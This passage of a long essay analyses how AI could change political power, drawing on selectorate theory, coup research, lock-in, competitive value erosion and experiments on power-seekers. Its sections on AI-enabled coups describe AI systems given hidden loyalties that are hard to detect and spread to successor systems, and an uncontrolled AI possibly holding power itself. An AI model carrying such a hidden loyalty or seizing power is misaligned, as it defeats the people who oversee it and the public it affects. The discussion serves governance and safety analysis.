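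The effect of coalition size follows from simple arithmetic. In the version that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, set out, g units of public goods cost pg in total, and giving z units of private goods to each of W coalition members costs Wz. Each member's satisfaction is √g + √z. If revenue is fixed, the mix that satisfies members most in a single period spends this share of the budget on public goods:

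W / (W + p).

With p at 1,000, the share rises from 9% for a coalition of 100 people to 50% for 1,000 and 99% for 100,000, because larger coalitions cost more to bribe.

A small coalition is also more loyal. If a ruler needs W supporters from a selectorate of S people, a supporter who defects to a challenger has a W/S chance of a place in the next coalition. That chance is 1% when a ruler needs 100 people out of 10,000, but about one-half in a two-party democracy. The challenger may promise more, but nobody can hold a new ruler to a promise made before taking power.

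Every leader in this theory wants first to stay in office and then to control as much money as possible, so leaders behave differently only because their incentives differ. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that civic-mindedness is neither necessary nor sufficient for good policy. They also find that the few autocrats who concentrate on public goods tend to lose office sooner. This creates a selection effect, in which the autocrats who remain are the ones who were willing to pay off their supporters.

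The evidence is consistent with the theory but does not establish causation. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that democratic leaders keep their jobs about half as long as autocrats, and that people in democracies live about 14 years longer than people under despots. But democracies also differ from autocracies in many other ways, including wealth. Other political scientists have criticised some of the theory's statistical tests, and its founders accepted part of the criticism but stood by the prediction about coalition size.

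A large coalition also protects only those who belong to it or benefit from what it wants. A leader who needs 80 million voters has good reason to provide clean water, but needing those votes gives the leader no reason to consider digital minds or people who will live in a thousand years. They have to rely on voters or leaders who happen to care about them.

### What happens when rulers need fewer people

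AI could reduce a ruler's need for taxpayers. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, government revenue is

R + N·r·f(g),

where N is the number of taxpayers, r is the tax rate and f(g) is output per person, which rises with public goods. R is revenue that needs little work from citizens, such as oil income or foreign aid. A ruler who lives on taxes has a selfish reason to keep people healthy, educated and free to communicate. If R is large, that reason weakens, and free speech and assembly mainly make it easier to organise a revolt. In their data, governments with large unearned revenues responded to the threat of revolution by cutting public goods and were more likely to become more authoritarian. Governments without such revenues provided more public goods and democratised.

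If machines did most of the work, income from AI might act like income from oil. The population could still end up richer. In the earlier example, shrinking the coalition from 1,000 people to 10 reduces the public share of the budget from 50% to about 1%, but if the budget also grows a hundredfold, total spending on public goods roughly doubles. This assumes that a challenger still competes for the ruler's supporters. The calculation also doesn't cover who makes the deferred choices, so people could be very comfortable and have no say in what happens to the rest of the universe.

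Rulers also need people to enforce their orders, and AI could change this more sharply. Past coups needed many people to take part or at least stand aside, and soldiers or officials who refused could stop one. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that replacing these people with AI removes their power to refuse. They worry about three situations in particular. Leaders might openly build military and government AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone might give AI systems a secret loyalty, which could be hard to detect and could spread as those systems help build their successors. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

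Access to such AI may not stay exclusive. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, argues that similar offensive capabilities will reach competitors and eventually open models. As they spread, smaller groups become able to cause targeted political disruption. This makes some kinds of coup easier to attempt without making power easier to keep, because a group that can disable a government's computers must then govern a country full of other groups with the same tools. Consolidating power probably requires a lead that rivals can't quickly close.

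Loyal AI would also change the ruler's choice of aides. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the ruler avoids able people because they can profit from betrayal. In a newer model that Gehlbach is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, the aide can even try to become the ruler. An AI adviser that reliably shared the ruler's goals could be extremely able without posing such a threat. The ruler would then be much better informed than most past autocrats, which favours deferral, but also much harder to remove.

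An AI system's loyalty is hard to guarantee because alignment methods are still imperfect. A ruler who can't check the system's goals still faces the old trade-off between loyalty and competence, and the engineers who train and inspect the system might become the new viziers. If nobody can control the system, it might end up holding power itself.

Several safeguards that MacAskill has suggested amount to keeping the coalition large. One is to restrict AI assistance with coups, and another is to buy military AI from several suppliers, so that no single company's loyalty is enough for a coup.

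### How power could become permanent

Past rulers aged, died and misjudged events, and their successors often wanted something else. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), argue that AGI could remove most of these sources of change. They are especially concerned with global value lock-in, after which powerful actors are likely to hold a much narrower range of values than seemed possible before.

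An institution could achieve this in roughly the following way.

1. It trains an AI system to understand and pursue a chosen set of values, which could be as complex as a constitution.
2. It stores many copies in different places and uses digital error correction, so that the record doesn't degrade.
3. It gives loyal AI systems the work of policing, defence and administration.
4. When a working system faces a new question, the institution can restart an original copy and ask what it would decide. It can also take a majority vote among copies with different experiences.
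5. It watches everyone else closely enough to stop them building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution, or leaving for space.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution with unchallenged economic and military power could last for millions or perhaps trillions of years. They leave open whether many people would want this. The values it preserves could include a rule that future decisions must be democratic, so the same methods could protect a long reflection. But an institution worried that its AI systems' values might change could also forbid reasoning that might change them, and in the extreme case stop philosophy altogether. Society would then have to make the deferred choices after it had stopped learning about them.

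A government could secure permanent power in stages. MacAskill describes this process, which the Forethought essay calls lock-in escape velocity. A government that is secure for 10 years might use them to become secure for another 20, and use those 20 to secure another 40. This depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Suppose the first period lasts 10 years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the government has a 90% chance of surviving each one. Its chance of surviving ten periods, which cover more than 10,000 years, is about 35%. If every period lasted only 10 years, its chance of surviving that long would be practically zero. If the periods double and the 10% risk also halves each time, the chance of never losing power is about 81%.

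MacAskill gives several reasons to expect the risk to fall. Rulers might live indefinitely or copy their minds, and they might design the next generation to approve of them, which would leave them little need for surveillance. Advanced technology would also bring fewer surprises. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, making governments easier to replace helps mainly when conditions change, so it would help less in a world with few surprises.

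Space settlement could make a distribution of power permanent even without a dictator. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, the first allocation could last indefinitely. A finders-keepers rule would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Either way, earlier competition for power or wealth, pursued for other reasons, would have decided how space is divided, which is one of the largest deferred choices.

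A ruler could want to keep power permanently without having an unusual wish for permanence, because power makes almost any goal easier to achieve, and a well-meaning ruler might think it reckless to risk a fascist successor. MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that someone will try to keep power permanently once that becomes possible.

### Which traits an AI-enabled takeover would reward

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill writes that he expects a global dictator to be worse than an average person. He says people likely to reach that position are more likely to have "dark tetrad" traits: narcissism, Machiavellianism (a manipulative, calculating approach to other people), psychopathy and sadism. Such a ruler would be more likely than an average person to do something extremely bad, such as torturing enemies for entertainment.

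A commenter replying to MacAskill accepted this as a description of history but doubted that it would hold for AI, because seizing power with AI might take less political manoeuvring and less will to dominate others, and more technical foresight and appreciation of the long-term stakes. The commenter argued that the resulting dictator's values should be compared with average values rather than ideal ones, and was unsure whether they would be worse, partly because of a low opinion of average values.

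The chance that the winner is ruthless depends heavily on how many stages of the contest still reward ruthlessness. Suppose that 5% of contenders are ruthless and that each of three stages makes a ruthless contender twice as likely to get through as anyone else. The odds that the winner is ruthless rise from 1:19 to 8:19, a probability of about 30%. If AI makes two of those stages neutral, the probability falls to about 10%, which is still about twice the starting 5%.

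Who attempts the takeover probably matters more than the tools they use. A president who used loyal military AI would already have been selected by a political career, and the head of an AI company by competition for money and talent. Planting a secret loyalty in an AI system could require technical skill and years of lying to colleagues, so it would favor people who plan ahead and deceive well. The commenter's argument is strongest for a small technical group that gains a sudden lead and hardly needs to manage anyone.

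Neither side has direct evidence, because nobody has yet used AI to take over a country. Studies of past leaders' personalities describe people who needed human supporters, so they may not apply to someone who can rely on AI instead. Even the optimistic argument covers only part of wisdom. Foresight about AI is a kind of knowledge, and someone can foresee that controlling the future will matter without caring much about the other people in it.

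### Promises made before the winner is known

Even if the contest selected for no trait, winning would change what a person has reason to do. Suppose five equal rivals compete for a prize of 100, and each values a share x at √x, so extra wealth matters less to someone already rich. Competing gives each rival a one-in-five chance of the whole prize, worth 0.2 × √100 = 2. An equal split gives each 20 for certain, worth √20 ≈ 4.5, so all five would gladly agree to share.

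Once one of them wins, keeping the whole prize is worth √100 = 10 to the winner, while honouring the agreement is still worth 4.5. The winner's values haven't changed since signing, but honouring the agreement now means giving up 80. A court that only forces the winner to share if caught won't deter a selfish winner, who can't end up worse off by breaking the agreement than by honouring it. If being caught means losing everything, the chance of being caught has to exceed 55% to deter a breach.

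The winner's values still matter after the win. If the winner gives each rival's welfare more than about 31% of the weight they give their own, sharing becomes the better choice. A moderately generous winner would therefore keep a promise to share even without a court to enforce it, so a winner who shares may be either generous or afraid of the court.

The case for equal shares also weakens as it becomes clear who is ahead. A rival who knows it has a 60% chance of winning values the contest at 6, which is more than an equal split is worth, and would reject any share below 36.

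The best-known proposal of this kind is the windfall clause, a legally binding promise by AI companies to donate a meaningful part of any extreme profits. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), who propose it in *The Windfall Clause*, give an indicative threshold of annual profits of at least 1% of the world's economic output, which is now more than $1 trillion. Any one company is unlikely to earn that much, so the promise costs little in expectation, and they argue this helps make it lawful for American directors to sign. In a talk with the same title, O'Keefe stressed that companies should commit before any of them comes close to such profits.

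*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a windfall clause, a commitment to share the winnings, to Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race. The clause makes losing to a rival less bad, which works like a reduction in enmity, so firms take fewer risks. Firms often become more willing to commit to a strong clause as they learn their positions, the opposite of what happens with the five rivals. This is probably because the clause also makes disaster less likely, which benefits the leader. Firms in the model have no incentive to leave the agreement during the race, although they may want to renegotiate it.

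The clause is harder to honour than to sign. The features that make it easy to sign also mean that payment comes due only if one company earns more than most governments collect. A court order binds such a company only if the state behind the court is still stronger than the company, or if the company's owners and staff insist on obeying. The signatory might also no longer be in control by then, because a government or a faction within the company could have taken over.

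The clause also leaves control with the company, which could donate most of its profits and still decide how its AI systems behave, whom they obey and who may use them. O'Keefe and colleagues present it as one tool among many, aimed mainly at inequality and lost jobs. A promise to share the deferred choices would be harder to write, because a share of a decision is harder to measure than a share of income.

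AI might eventually make promises easier to enforce. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build all their military and police AI systems to uphold a treaty, and check each other's systems with tools for reading an AI system's goals. Neither country could then break the treaty by giving an order. The tools would have to be much better than today's, and the arrangement could also make a bad treaty permanent. The five rivals could use this arrangement to guarantee their shares of 20, provided they installed and tested the systems while each of them still expected to need the protection.

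## Arguments about which values survive long competition

Perhaps nobody will consolidate power. Countries, companies and alliances may go on competing for centuries, and whoever is left will make the deferred choices. One fear is that this competition will wear away every value that doesn't help its holder win. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote *Safety Not Guaranteed*, calls this value erosion. According to Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Dafoe starts from the pressure intense competition puts on people to cut corners on safety. It gives them the same reason to sacrifice anything else they value that slows them down.

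Even a small handicap matters over enough generations. Suppose two groups start with equal resources and one gains 1% more in each generation. The slower group's share falls from 50% to 48% after 10 generations, 27% after 100, and less than 0.01% after 1,000. Much of the disagreement is about whether good values create a handicap like this, and how many generations the competition would last.

### How competition could wear values away

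The economist Robin Hanson worked out an extreme case. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagines ships that land at a star, grow a colony there and send out more ships. Colonists differ in what they value and run their own affairs. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever arrives first gets it. At the front of the wave, where every star is still empty, each colony can expect to found this many new ones:

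G = R / (C × A)

Here R is the colony's resources when it launches its ships, C is the resources needed to build a ship, and A is the number of ships that have to set out for one to survive. If G is above 1, some colonies can launch sooner, with fewer resources, and still leave a successor. Their descendants pull ahead and become the new front. This repeats until G is 1. If one ship in 100 survives the journey, a colony at the front launches as soon as it has enough to build 100 ships, and has nothing left for anything else.

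The colonists at the front therefore end up with whatever values keep them there, regardless of what the founders wanted. In Hanson's model, they have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep pace with the wave, and in some versions the best-adapted ones would stay in the solar system until economic growth slowed. Unlike the imagined deliberator, these colonists are patient only about expansion.

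Competition might also change people themselves. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) supposes that people can copy their minds into computers. The copies, called uploads, can buy skills from specialists instead of keeping their own. The most competitive uploads hire modules to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and eventually to manage their lives. Uploads who prefer to do things for themselves are less efficient and are gradually outcompeted. The result could be a rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious. In a milder version, the workers are conscious but do nothing except drudgery, because love, art, games and philosophy no longer help anyone compete. Losing philosophy would be a serious problem if people had left the largest moral questions for these successors to answer.

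People today do many things that don't maximise their number of descendants. Bostrom thinks this freedom may be temporary, because it depends on slow human reproduction and on tastes that evolved in other conditions. Uploaded minds could double their numbers in days, and incomes would then fall until only the efficient could afford to reproduce. Music and dancing might survive as ways to show off abilities, like a peacock's tail. But an auditor could probably check an upload's abilities more cheaply, and some forms of showing off, such as publicly destroying one's wealth, have little value anyway.

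This could be a disaster even if good values survived. People who hold them could stay as numerous but own a shrinking share of the world's wealth, leaving them little say when a deferred choice came due. Bostrom offers this as a possibility, not a prediction, to undermine the belief that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has produced minds and culture.

### Three conditions that could prevent it

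Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future could still turn out well. The main historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over land. But early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers. Most people would probably not have chosen this, though nobody could choose for everyone.

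Competition could produce such a future by settling into a stable pattern, especially if technological change slows and the same practices stay advantageous indefinitely. It could also change what people value, so that even if they later stopped competing and chose deliberately, competition would already have shaped the values they used to choose. This is a particular problem for deferral because it could look like success. A peaceful society might deliberate for as long as it liked and choose freely, but with values it acquired because they once helped someone win.

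Assadi describes three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. Separate powers could coordinate without a central authority, as fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did in the 1970s. They prevented overfishing by drawing lots for fishing spots, moving along one spot each day and policing the system themselves. Finally, if defence were much easier than attack, groups could ignore their competitors, as some hunter-gatherers on remote islands did until farmers had ships that could reach them.

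If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Assadi doesn't give numbers. Someone who chose 80%, 60% and 50% would get at least 24%, before allowing for extinction or a takeover by AI systems. For the result to fall below 1%, three equal figures would each have to be about 21%, which would take a lot of confidence about the distant future.

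Bostrom thinks that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power, could control evolution permanently. The singleton could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a self-enforcing moral code. It might tax mindless outsourcing and subsidise lives worth living. A smaller power that tried this alone would fall behind powers that didn't. If it foresaw this, it might abandon the policy before anyone overtook it, so incentives would produce the same conduct as selection, but much sooner.

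A world government would stop competition from eroding values, but whoever set it up would probably have won a very large contest first. Assadi warns that it could turn into a global tyranny, which might last longer than national ones have because its subjects would have no outside world to compare it with.

### Copying the winner's methods

Values may matter less for winning than these arguments imply. Almost anyone with long-term aims first needs wealth, technology and security. People with good aims can acquire these the same way as everyone else and use them differently later. The strategy-stealing assumption builds on this idea. It claims that actors with good values can copy any rival's way of gaining power and so keep their share of it. The name comes from a proof in the mathematics of games that the second player in some games can't have a winning strategy, because the first player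 could make a harmless opening move and then use that strategy.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano starts with a world in which AI systems with their own goals control 1% of resources and humans control 99%. If the humans split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI systems, then by symmetry all 100 parties should expect the same share. Humans would end up with 99% of the universe's resources on average. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

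Carl Shulman applies similar reasoning to space. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* recounts his comparison of "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the universe with people leading rich and happy lives, with "Locusts", who want only to expand. Eudaimonians should be able to expand almost as fast, because they can settle first and create the good lives afterwards. The instruction to do so would take up very little of a space probe's memory. If it slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling 10 billion light years, and luck would make a much bigger difference than that. The gap also couldn't grow forever, because the expansion of the universe puts the most distant galaxies out of reach.

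The instruction could tell the probes to wait for orders from home, without specifying a good life. The orders would travel at the speed of light and catch up with the probes unless people deliberated for so long that the expansion of the universe had carried them out of range. This might answer DiGiovanni's worry that settlers will leave before any shared reflection has got far. People could claim most of the reachable universe and decide later what to do with it, though whoever controlled the transmitter would then make that decision.

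The plan takes a lot of self-control because everyone at every stage has to keep putting off what they care about, though probes may be better at this than people. Bostrom agrees that digital copying can avoid random errors. But he doubts that anyone could foresee how advanced minds will change as they grow, learn and combine, except by creating a completely static society.

The effect of selection also depends on the number of generations. *Space races* points out that settlers in Hanson's model make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Probes that fly straight to distant galaxies would go through only a few. In the earlier example, ten generations of a 1% handicap reduced the slower group's share by about 2.5 percentage points, a loss most people would accept to keep their values.

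### Races that everyone regrets, and real handicaps

Some competition makes everyone worse off by their own standards. In an arms race, both sides would rather have small arsenals and spend the money on something else. Two civilisations that hope to use a galaxy later would both regret burning it to reach the next one slightly sooner. Everyone therefore has a reason to sign an agreement that ends the waste. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, concludes that how people's descendants treat their environment will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

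Coordination may get easier. Assadi mentions treaties under which governments forfeit large deposits if they cheat, and machines that rivals build together to enforce a deal. But building such machines with an enemy is risky. In a 2015 programming competition, entrants had to write warhead inspection software that looked legitimate but would pass fakes. The winning program accepted an object with very little fissile material as a warhead.

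An agreement can't help in the same way when one side wants what the other regrets. A Locust cares only about going faster and burns the galaxy to do it, so it has nothing to gain from a treaty. In a contest like this, good values are a handicap and the strategy-stealing assumption fails.

The symmetry argument can also fail when a ruthless rival will take risks that a decent actor won't. Suppose that two powers each have a way to seize control that works 70% of the time and destroys everything the other 30%. If neither uses it, each has an even chance of winning. The ruthless power values its own victory at 100 and everything else at 0, so it will strike if it gets the chance, because striking gives it an expected 70 and holding back gives it 50. The decent power also values its own victory at 100, but it values life under its rival at 75. If it can move first, it expects 70 from striking,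 52.5 from waiting for its rival to strike, and 75 from surrendering, so it surrenders. The symmetry argument doesn't apply because the two sides aren't dividing a fixed prize. The decent power loses because it prefers its rival's victory to a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the same low enmity makes teams more careful.

Good actors could have several other handicaps. They may refuse to lie, steal or break promises. They may have to protect frail human bodies, while a rival made entirely of machines would not. They will spend resources on making sure that their successors and AI systems share their values, while a rival who doesn't care what its successors want can use those resources for something else. Some ideas also persuade people more easily than others, whatever their merits. And if exploitation or tyranny turned out to be the most efficient way to run an economy, people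 who object to it couldn't copy it for a thousand years and put things right afterwards, because much of the harm they wanted to prevent would already have happened.

Reflection is probably the competitive handicap that matters most for deferral. It takes time, and those who stop to think can fall behind when capabilities are growing quickly. It can also rule out options, because someone who asks whether a plan would cause suffering may have to drop it, while someone who never asks can go ahead, even if the answer would have horrified them. The winner doesn't necessarily have worse values than the loser, and the two might have agreed if both had made time to think the question through. A careless winner could still reflect once the contest was over, but would have had little practice at it.

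An actor with false beliefs about weapons, markets or its rivals' intentions will tend to lose to one with accurate beliefs. Knowledge and careful reasoning should therefore survive competition better than concern for outsiders or a willingness to reconsider one's aims, as in the struggle to consolidate power, but many of the deferred choices are about aims.

How much these handicaps matter depends on the competition, since bad actors can also have taboos, vulnerable people to protect and creeds that take resources to enforce. A reputation for honesty also attracts allies. Good values have to keep up only with the rivals that exist, which may be much less formidable than a pure Locust.

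### How strong is the selection?

Buhler's thesis is that some values favour expansion more than others, so the civilisations and AI systems that control the most resources will tend, other things being equal, to hold the values that favour it most. This selection can happen within a civilisation or between civilisations that compete for space. Buhler expects it to be much stronger within a civilisation, because there is more to select from, unless an early lock-in stops it. Advanced AI could speed it up. Buhler regards the thesis as trivially true but is quite unsure how much it matters.

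The main objection comes from Shulman's argument that if almost everyone has a reason to expand first and pursue their real aims later, selection has few differences to act on. But waiting suits people who want to create happiness better than people who want to prevent suffering, because the race itself may cause suffering, for example in wars or in the minds of the machines that do the work. Competition might therefore most disadvantage the values of the people Gloor writes for.

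One commenter on Buhler's essay thinks selection within our civilisation is fairly weak. The people trying to control AGI seem more acquisitive than average but not drastically so, and the trend could reverse if the US government nationalised their projects. Strong selection requires many diverse competitors and a lot of time. Buhler replied that selection has hardly begun, because nobody is racing to settle space yet. Once that race starts, Buhler expects cautious people who compete separately to lose. Those who join a less cautious group to restrain it will mostly be forced out or change their values, and the few who remain will be those who don't push very hard for restraint.

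Another commenter compared the most advanced technology to the summit of a mountain. If many routes lead there, people who refuse to take one can take another. But if the only route involves creating minds that suffer, people who refuse will never reach the top and will be at the mercy of those who do.

The contest over AI also follows a long series of earlier ones. One species came to dominate Earth. Some regions had a head start in farming and industry, some states became richer and more technologically advanced, and a few companies gathered the skill, capital and computing power to train the largest AI models. Now a small number of people compete for influence over what those companies build. If each stage was close to winner-takes-all, these people should be a narrow group. They would probably be highly intelligent, good at working with others, keen on status or influence, wealthy, and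 resident in one of a few technology centres.

This description is plausible, but partly because it resembles the people who run AI companies today, so it hardly tests the theory. Nobody has measured how strongly each stage selects. The early stages also explain little about who rises within the winning group. Humans outcompeted other apes, but that doesn't make a chief executive any more or less kind than the average human. Later stages can favor different traits, since a trait that helps someone win an election may not help them run a laboratory.

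### Separating deliberation from competition

Christiano's proposed answer to the worry, in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, is to keep competition from influencing what people conclude when they deliberate. Deliberation here means working out what one wants, learning, and settling disagreements with others, while competition means making money, campaigning, fighting and so on.

Without AI, people can separate deliberation from competition only to a limited extent. Two rivals can compete now and deliberate later, but years of competing will have changed them both. If they had AI systems that reliably pursued their interests, they could leave the earning and fighting to those systems and spend their own time thinking. Once they knew what they wanted, they would tell the systems how to use whatever the systems had gained. Pausing all competition would have a similar effect but would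 be harder to arrange, because it would mean stopping any economic development that might give one side an advantage.

Alice and Bob would have to let their AI systems plan ahead, because an owner who thinks only about this year's wishes will lose to a rival with a plan for the century. An owner could instead ask the AI to gain influence that can serve almost any later purpose, but would then have to trust strategies that may be beyond any human's understanding.

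Conversation is the hardest activity to protect. Alice and Bob need to hear each other's arguments, but each has a motive to mislead the other, and to become smarter quickly to do it better. They could deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time, but they would learn less, and neither could be sure that the other hadn't turned hostile. They should also agree on how to treat the loser before they know who it is, for the same reason as the five rivals who considered sharing a prize. But if they take too long to reach an agreement, their AI systems may settle the contest before they reach one. One odd but ingenious suggestion is that both avoid learning the result until they have agreed.

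Even if all this worked, it would protect what Alice and Bob think, but not how much each gets to decide. If Alice's systems won most of the resources, her conclusions would count most. People with no powerful AI system of their own wouldn't be part of the arrangement. The people deciding later would be whoever owned the systems at the start, with more time to think. That is much better than handing the future to whoever expands fastest, but it's only as good as the original group of owners.

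Christiano acknowledges that removing competitive pressure also has a downside. At present, people who never think about how to use their resources tend to lose them, and so do communities whose habits of reasoning lead them to absurd conclusions. With a guaranteed share, both could keep what they had indefinitely. A commenter on the essay contrasts a "rosy view", in which a few people go wrong and competition weeds them out, with a pessimistic one, in which nearly everyone goes wrong and progress depends on competition. The commenter sees little empirical evidence that permanent backsliding would be widespread. A compromise would be to keep the safer kinds of competition, such as states competing to be the best place to live, but not war.

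### The record of democracies

Liberal democracies are a rough test of whether decent institutions are a handicap. They tolerate dissent, share power, protect people who can't fight, and often decide slowly. Even so, the leading democracies were on the winning side in both world wars and the Cold War, and most of the world's richest countries are democracies.

Britain and the United States also did some strategy stealing during the Second World War. They censored the news and bombed cities, and Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945. Britain then returned quickly to its usual arrangements, and voters removed Winston Churchill before the war with Japan had ended. This is encouraging for anyone who plans to compete first and return to their values later, although the United States kept the nuclear weapons it had developed during the war.

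But the record is short. If each of the three great contests had been a coin toss, the democracies would have had a one in eight chance of winning all three. The United States, with its huge economy and an ocean on either side, took part in all three, so size and geography may explain these wins as much as elections do. The Soviet Union did much of the fighting against Germany, and China grew faster than almost any democracy for about three decades after 1978. Political systems that nobody has tried yet might also beat all the existing ones.

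Assadi gives another reason not to rely on recent experience. Technology has changed so quickly that each stage has ended before the institutions best suited to it could displace their competitors. If technological change slowed down, the best-suited institutions would have much longer to do so.

Democracies may also have done well because they had willing soldiers, educated workers and inventors who were free to experiment. These advantages would matter less if AI did the fighting and most of the work.

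## Experiments on who seeks power and how they use it

The arguments about races and long competition rest on guesses about who wants power and how they use it. Experiments can replace some of these guesses with evidence. When a leader outside the laboratory behaves badly, it is very hard to tell whether they were bad all along or changed in office. Researchers can separate these explanations by assigning power at random.

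### People who want to be in charge

In *How do you identify a good manager?* (2026), Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues tested whether people who want to manage others are good at it. A team may do well because it has a good manager or because its members are clever, and a single result can't show which. The researchers therefore brought 555 people (average age 25) to a laboratory at the University of Essex and had each manager lead four randomly assigned teams in turn.

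1. Everyone first took individual tests of numerical, spatial and analytical reasoning.
2. A manager and two workers then solved similar problems together for eight minutes. The manager decided who worked on what. The team's score was its score on whichever type of problem it did worst, so the manager had to notice what was falling behind.
3. The researchers predicted each team's score from its members' individual results and subtracted the prediction from the actual score.
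4. They averaged the differences across the manager's four teams.

If a manager's four teams perform better than predicted by 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 standard deviations, the manager's estimated contribution is the average, 0.25 standard deviations. One such result could be luck, but luck probably doesn't explain four in a row. Managers mattered about as much as the combined skill of their workers.

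Before the team task, everyone rated from 1 to 10 how much they wanted to be the manager. In 20 sessions the people who most wanted the job got it, and in the other 19 managers were picked by lottery. Managers and workers earned the same on average, so money was not a reason to prefer either role. Teams whose managers had most wanted the job scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than teams with managers picked by lottery, which would move a team from the 50th percentile to about the 45th. With more controls, the gap was about 0.10 standard deviations.

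Weidmann and colleagues conclude that volunteers perform worse than other people, but the estimate is noisy (p = 0.09), with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.27 worse to 0.02 better. The experiment gives stronger evidence that volunteers aren't much better, which is still a problem for any system that relies on ambitious people putting themselves forward.

Overconfidence may be part of the explanation. When managers compared their performance with that of others, those who had wanted the job overrated themselves by 0.41 standard deviations more than those who had no strong wish for it. Among the keen managers, those who rated their people skills highest tended to do worst on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of −0.37). Lottery managers showed no significant relationship. These analyses were exploratory, so they don't establish that overconfidence caused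 the poor results.

Among managers chosen by lottery, only fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and economic decision-making skill (the ability to allocate scarce resources well) clearly predicted success. Age, gender, work experience and personality did not predict it. In a simulation, appointing the third of people with the best economic decision-making scores produced managers who contributed 0.7 standard deviations more than volunteers.

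Employers seem to notice some of this talent. Weidmann and colleagues found LinkedIn career histories for 73 of their managers. The average manager received 0.25 promotions a year, and those who had done one standard deviation better in the laboratory received 0.16 more. A contest that tests performance could therefore correct some of the harm done by choosing volunteers. But the keen managers also listed more management skills on their profiles, an average of 4.1 against 2.4 for lottery managers, so an employer who relies on how people describe themselves may still favour the keen ones.

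The managers earned a bonus when their teams did well, while the workers' pay was fixed. A manager had nothing to gain by exploiting the team, and a selfish manager had the same reason to do a good job as a kind one. The experiment therefore measured competence, which corresponds to the knowledge and careful reasoning that are part of wisdom.

### When dishonest people want the job

Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, gave students in India a dice task in which they could cheat for money. Those who cheated were more likely to want government jobs, and those who showed more concern for others were less likely to. Cheating on the task also predicted corrupt behaviour among serving civil servants, which suggests that it measures dishonesty that carries over to the job. Choosing the most able applicants would not have changed the average level of dishonesty,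 so tests like those that identified good managers in Essex may not keep out dishonest applicants.

The relationship was reversed in Denmark, which often ranks as the world's least corrupt country. In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), Barfort, Harmon and colleagues studied 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. Graduates in these fields make up much of the country's administration, including all of its deputy secretaries at the time.

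Each student thought of a number from 1 to 6, watched a die roll on a screen, and then reported the number they had thought of. A match paid 2 kroner, about 33 US cents. Nobody can prove that a person lied about a thought, but an honest student should match only about one roll in six. If a student reports Y matches in 40 rolls, the estimated share of rolls on which they cheated is

6/5 × (Y/40 − 1/6).

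Someone who reports 20 matches has an estimated cheat rate of 40%. Between 14% and 17% of the students hardly ever cheated, and between 17% and 23% cheated almost every time. Students who ranked public administration in their top two of eight career choices cheated 36% of the time on average, compared with 46% for the rest.

Money explains part of the difference. Starting pay in Danish public jobs is typically about 5,000 kroner ($833) a month lower than in private ones. Barfort and colleagues found that students who cared most about pay cheated more and preferred private employers, while those who gave more to charity cheated less and preferred public service. Controlling for these two motives reduced the link between honesty and career choice by 30%. When students chose between jobs at various hypothetical wages, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest students to public service.

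Comparing two countries can't show what reverses the pattern, because they differ in too many ways, and the students were stating preferences about careers that most had not begun. Barfort and colleagues also mention an Indonesian study that found no relationship between bribery in a game and wanting to work in government. A plausible reading is that dishonest people go where dishonesty or ambition is best rewarded. If so, control of very powerful AI would attract them unless it came with modest pay and close supervision.

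Making power harder to obtain might not keep dishonest people out. *Selection effects on dishonest behavior* reports experiments in which people could choose whether to enter a task that allowed cheating. Charging for entry reduced interest in the task, but those who paid cheated more intensely. This could happen if an honest person expects to gain 10 from a position and a dishonest one expects 30, since a fee of 20 would deter only the honest person. Years of fundraising or fighting off rivals could work the same way. A message about social norms, meant to discourage entry, also backfired.

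*Public sector culture does not increase honest behavior* reports that, in trials in five countries, reminding public employees of their professional identity did not make them more honest when they then had a chance to cheat. A short reminder is a poor substitute for years of working among honest colleagues, so an institution's culture might still make its members more honest. But the result gives some reason to think that recruitment affects honesty more than culture does.

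### Recruiting different candidates in Pakistan

Appeals to different motives can lead different people to seek power. In *Good Politicians*, Gulzar and Khan (2025) tested this in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a Pakistani province of about thirty million people. A 2013 law had created elected councils there for villages of 2,000 to 10,000 people, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments on poverty.

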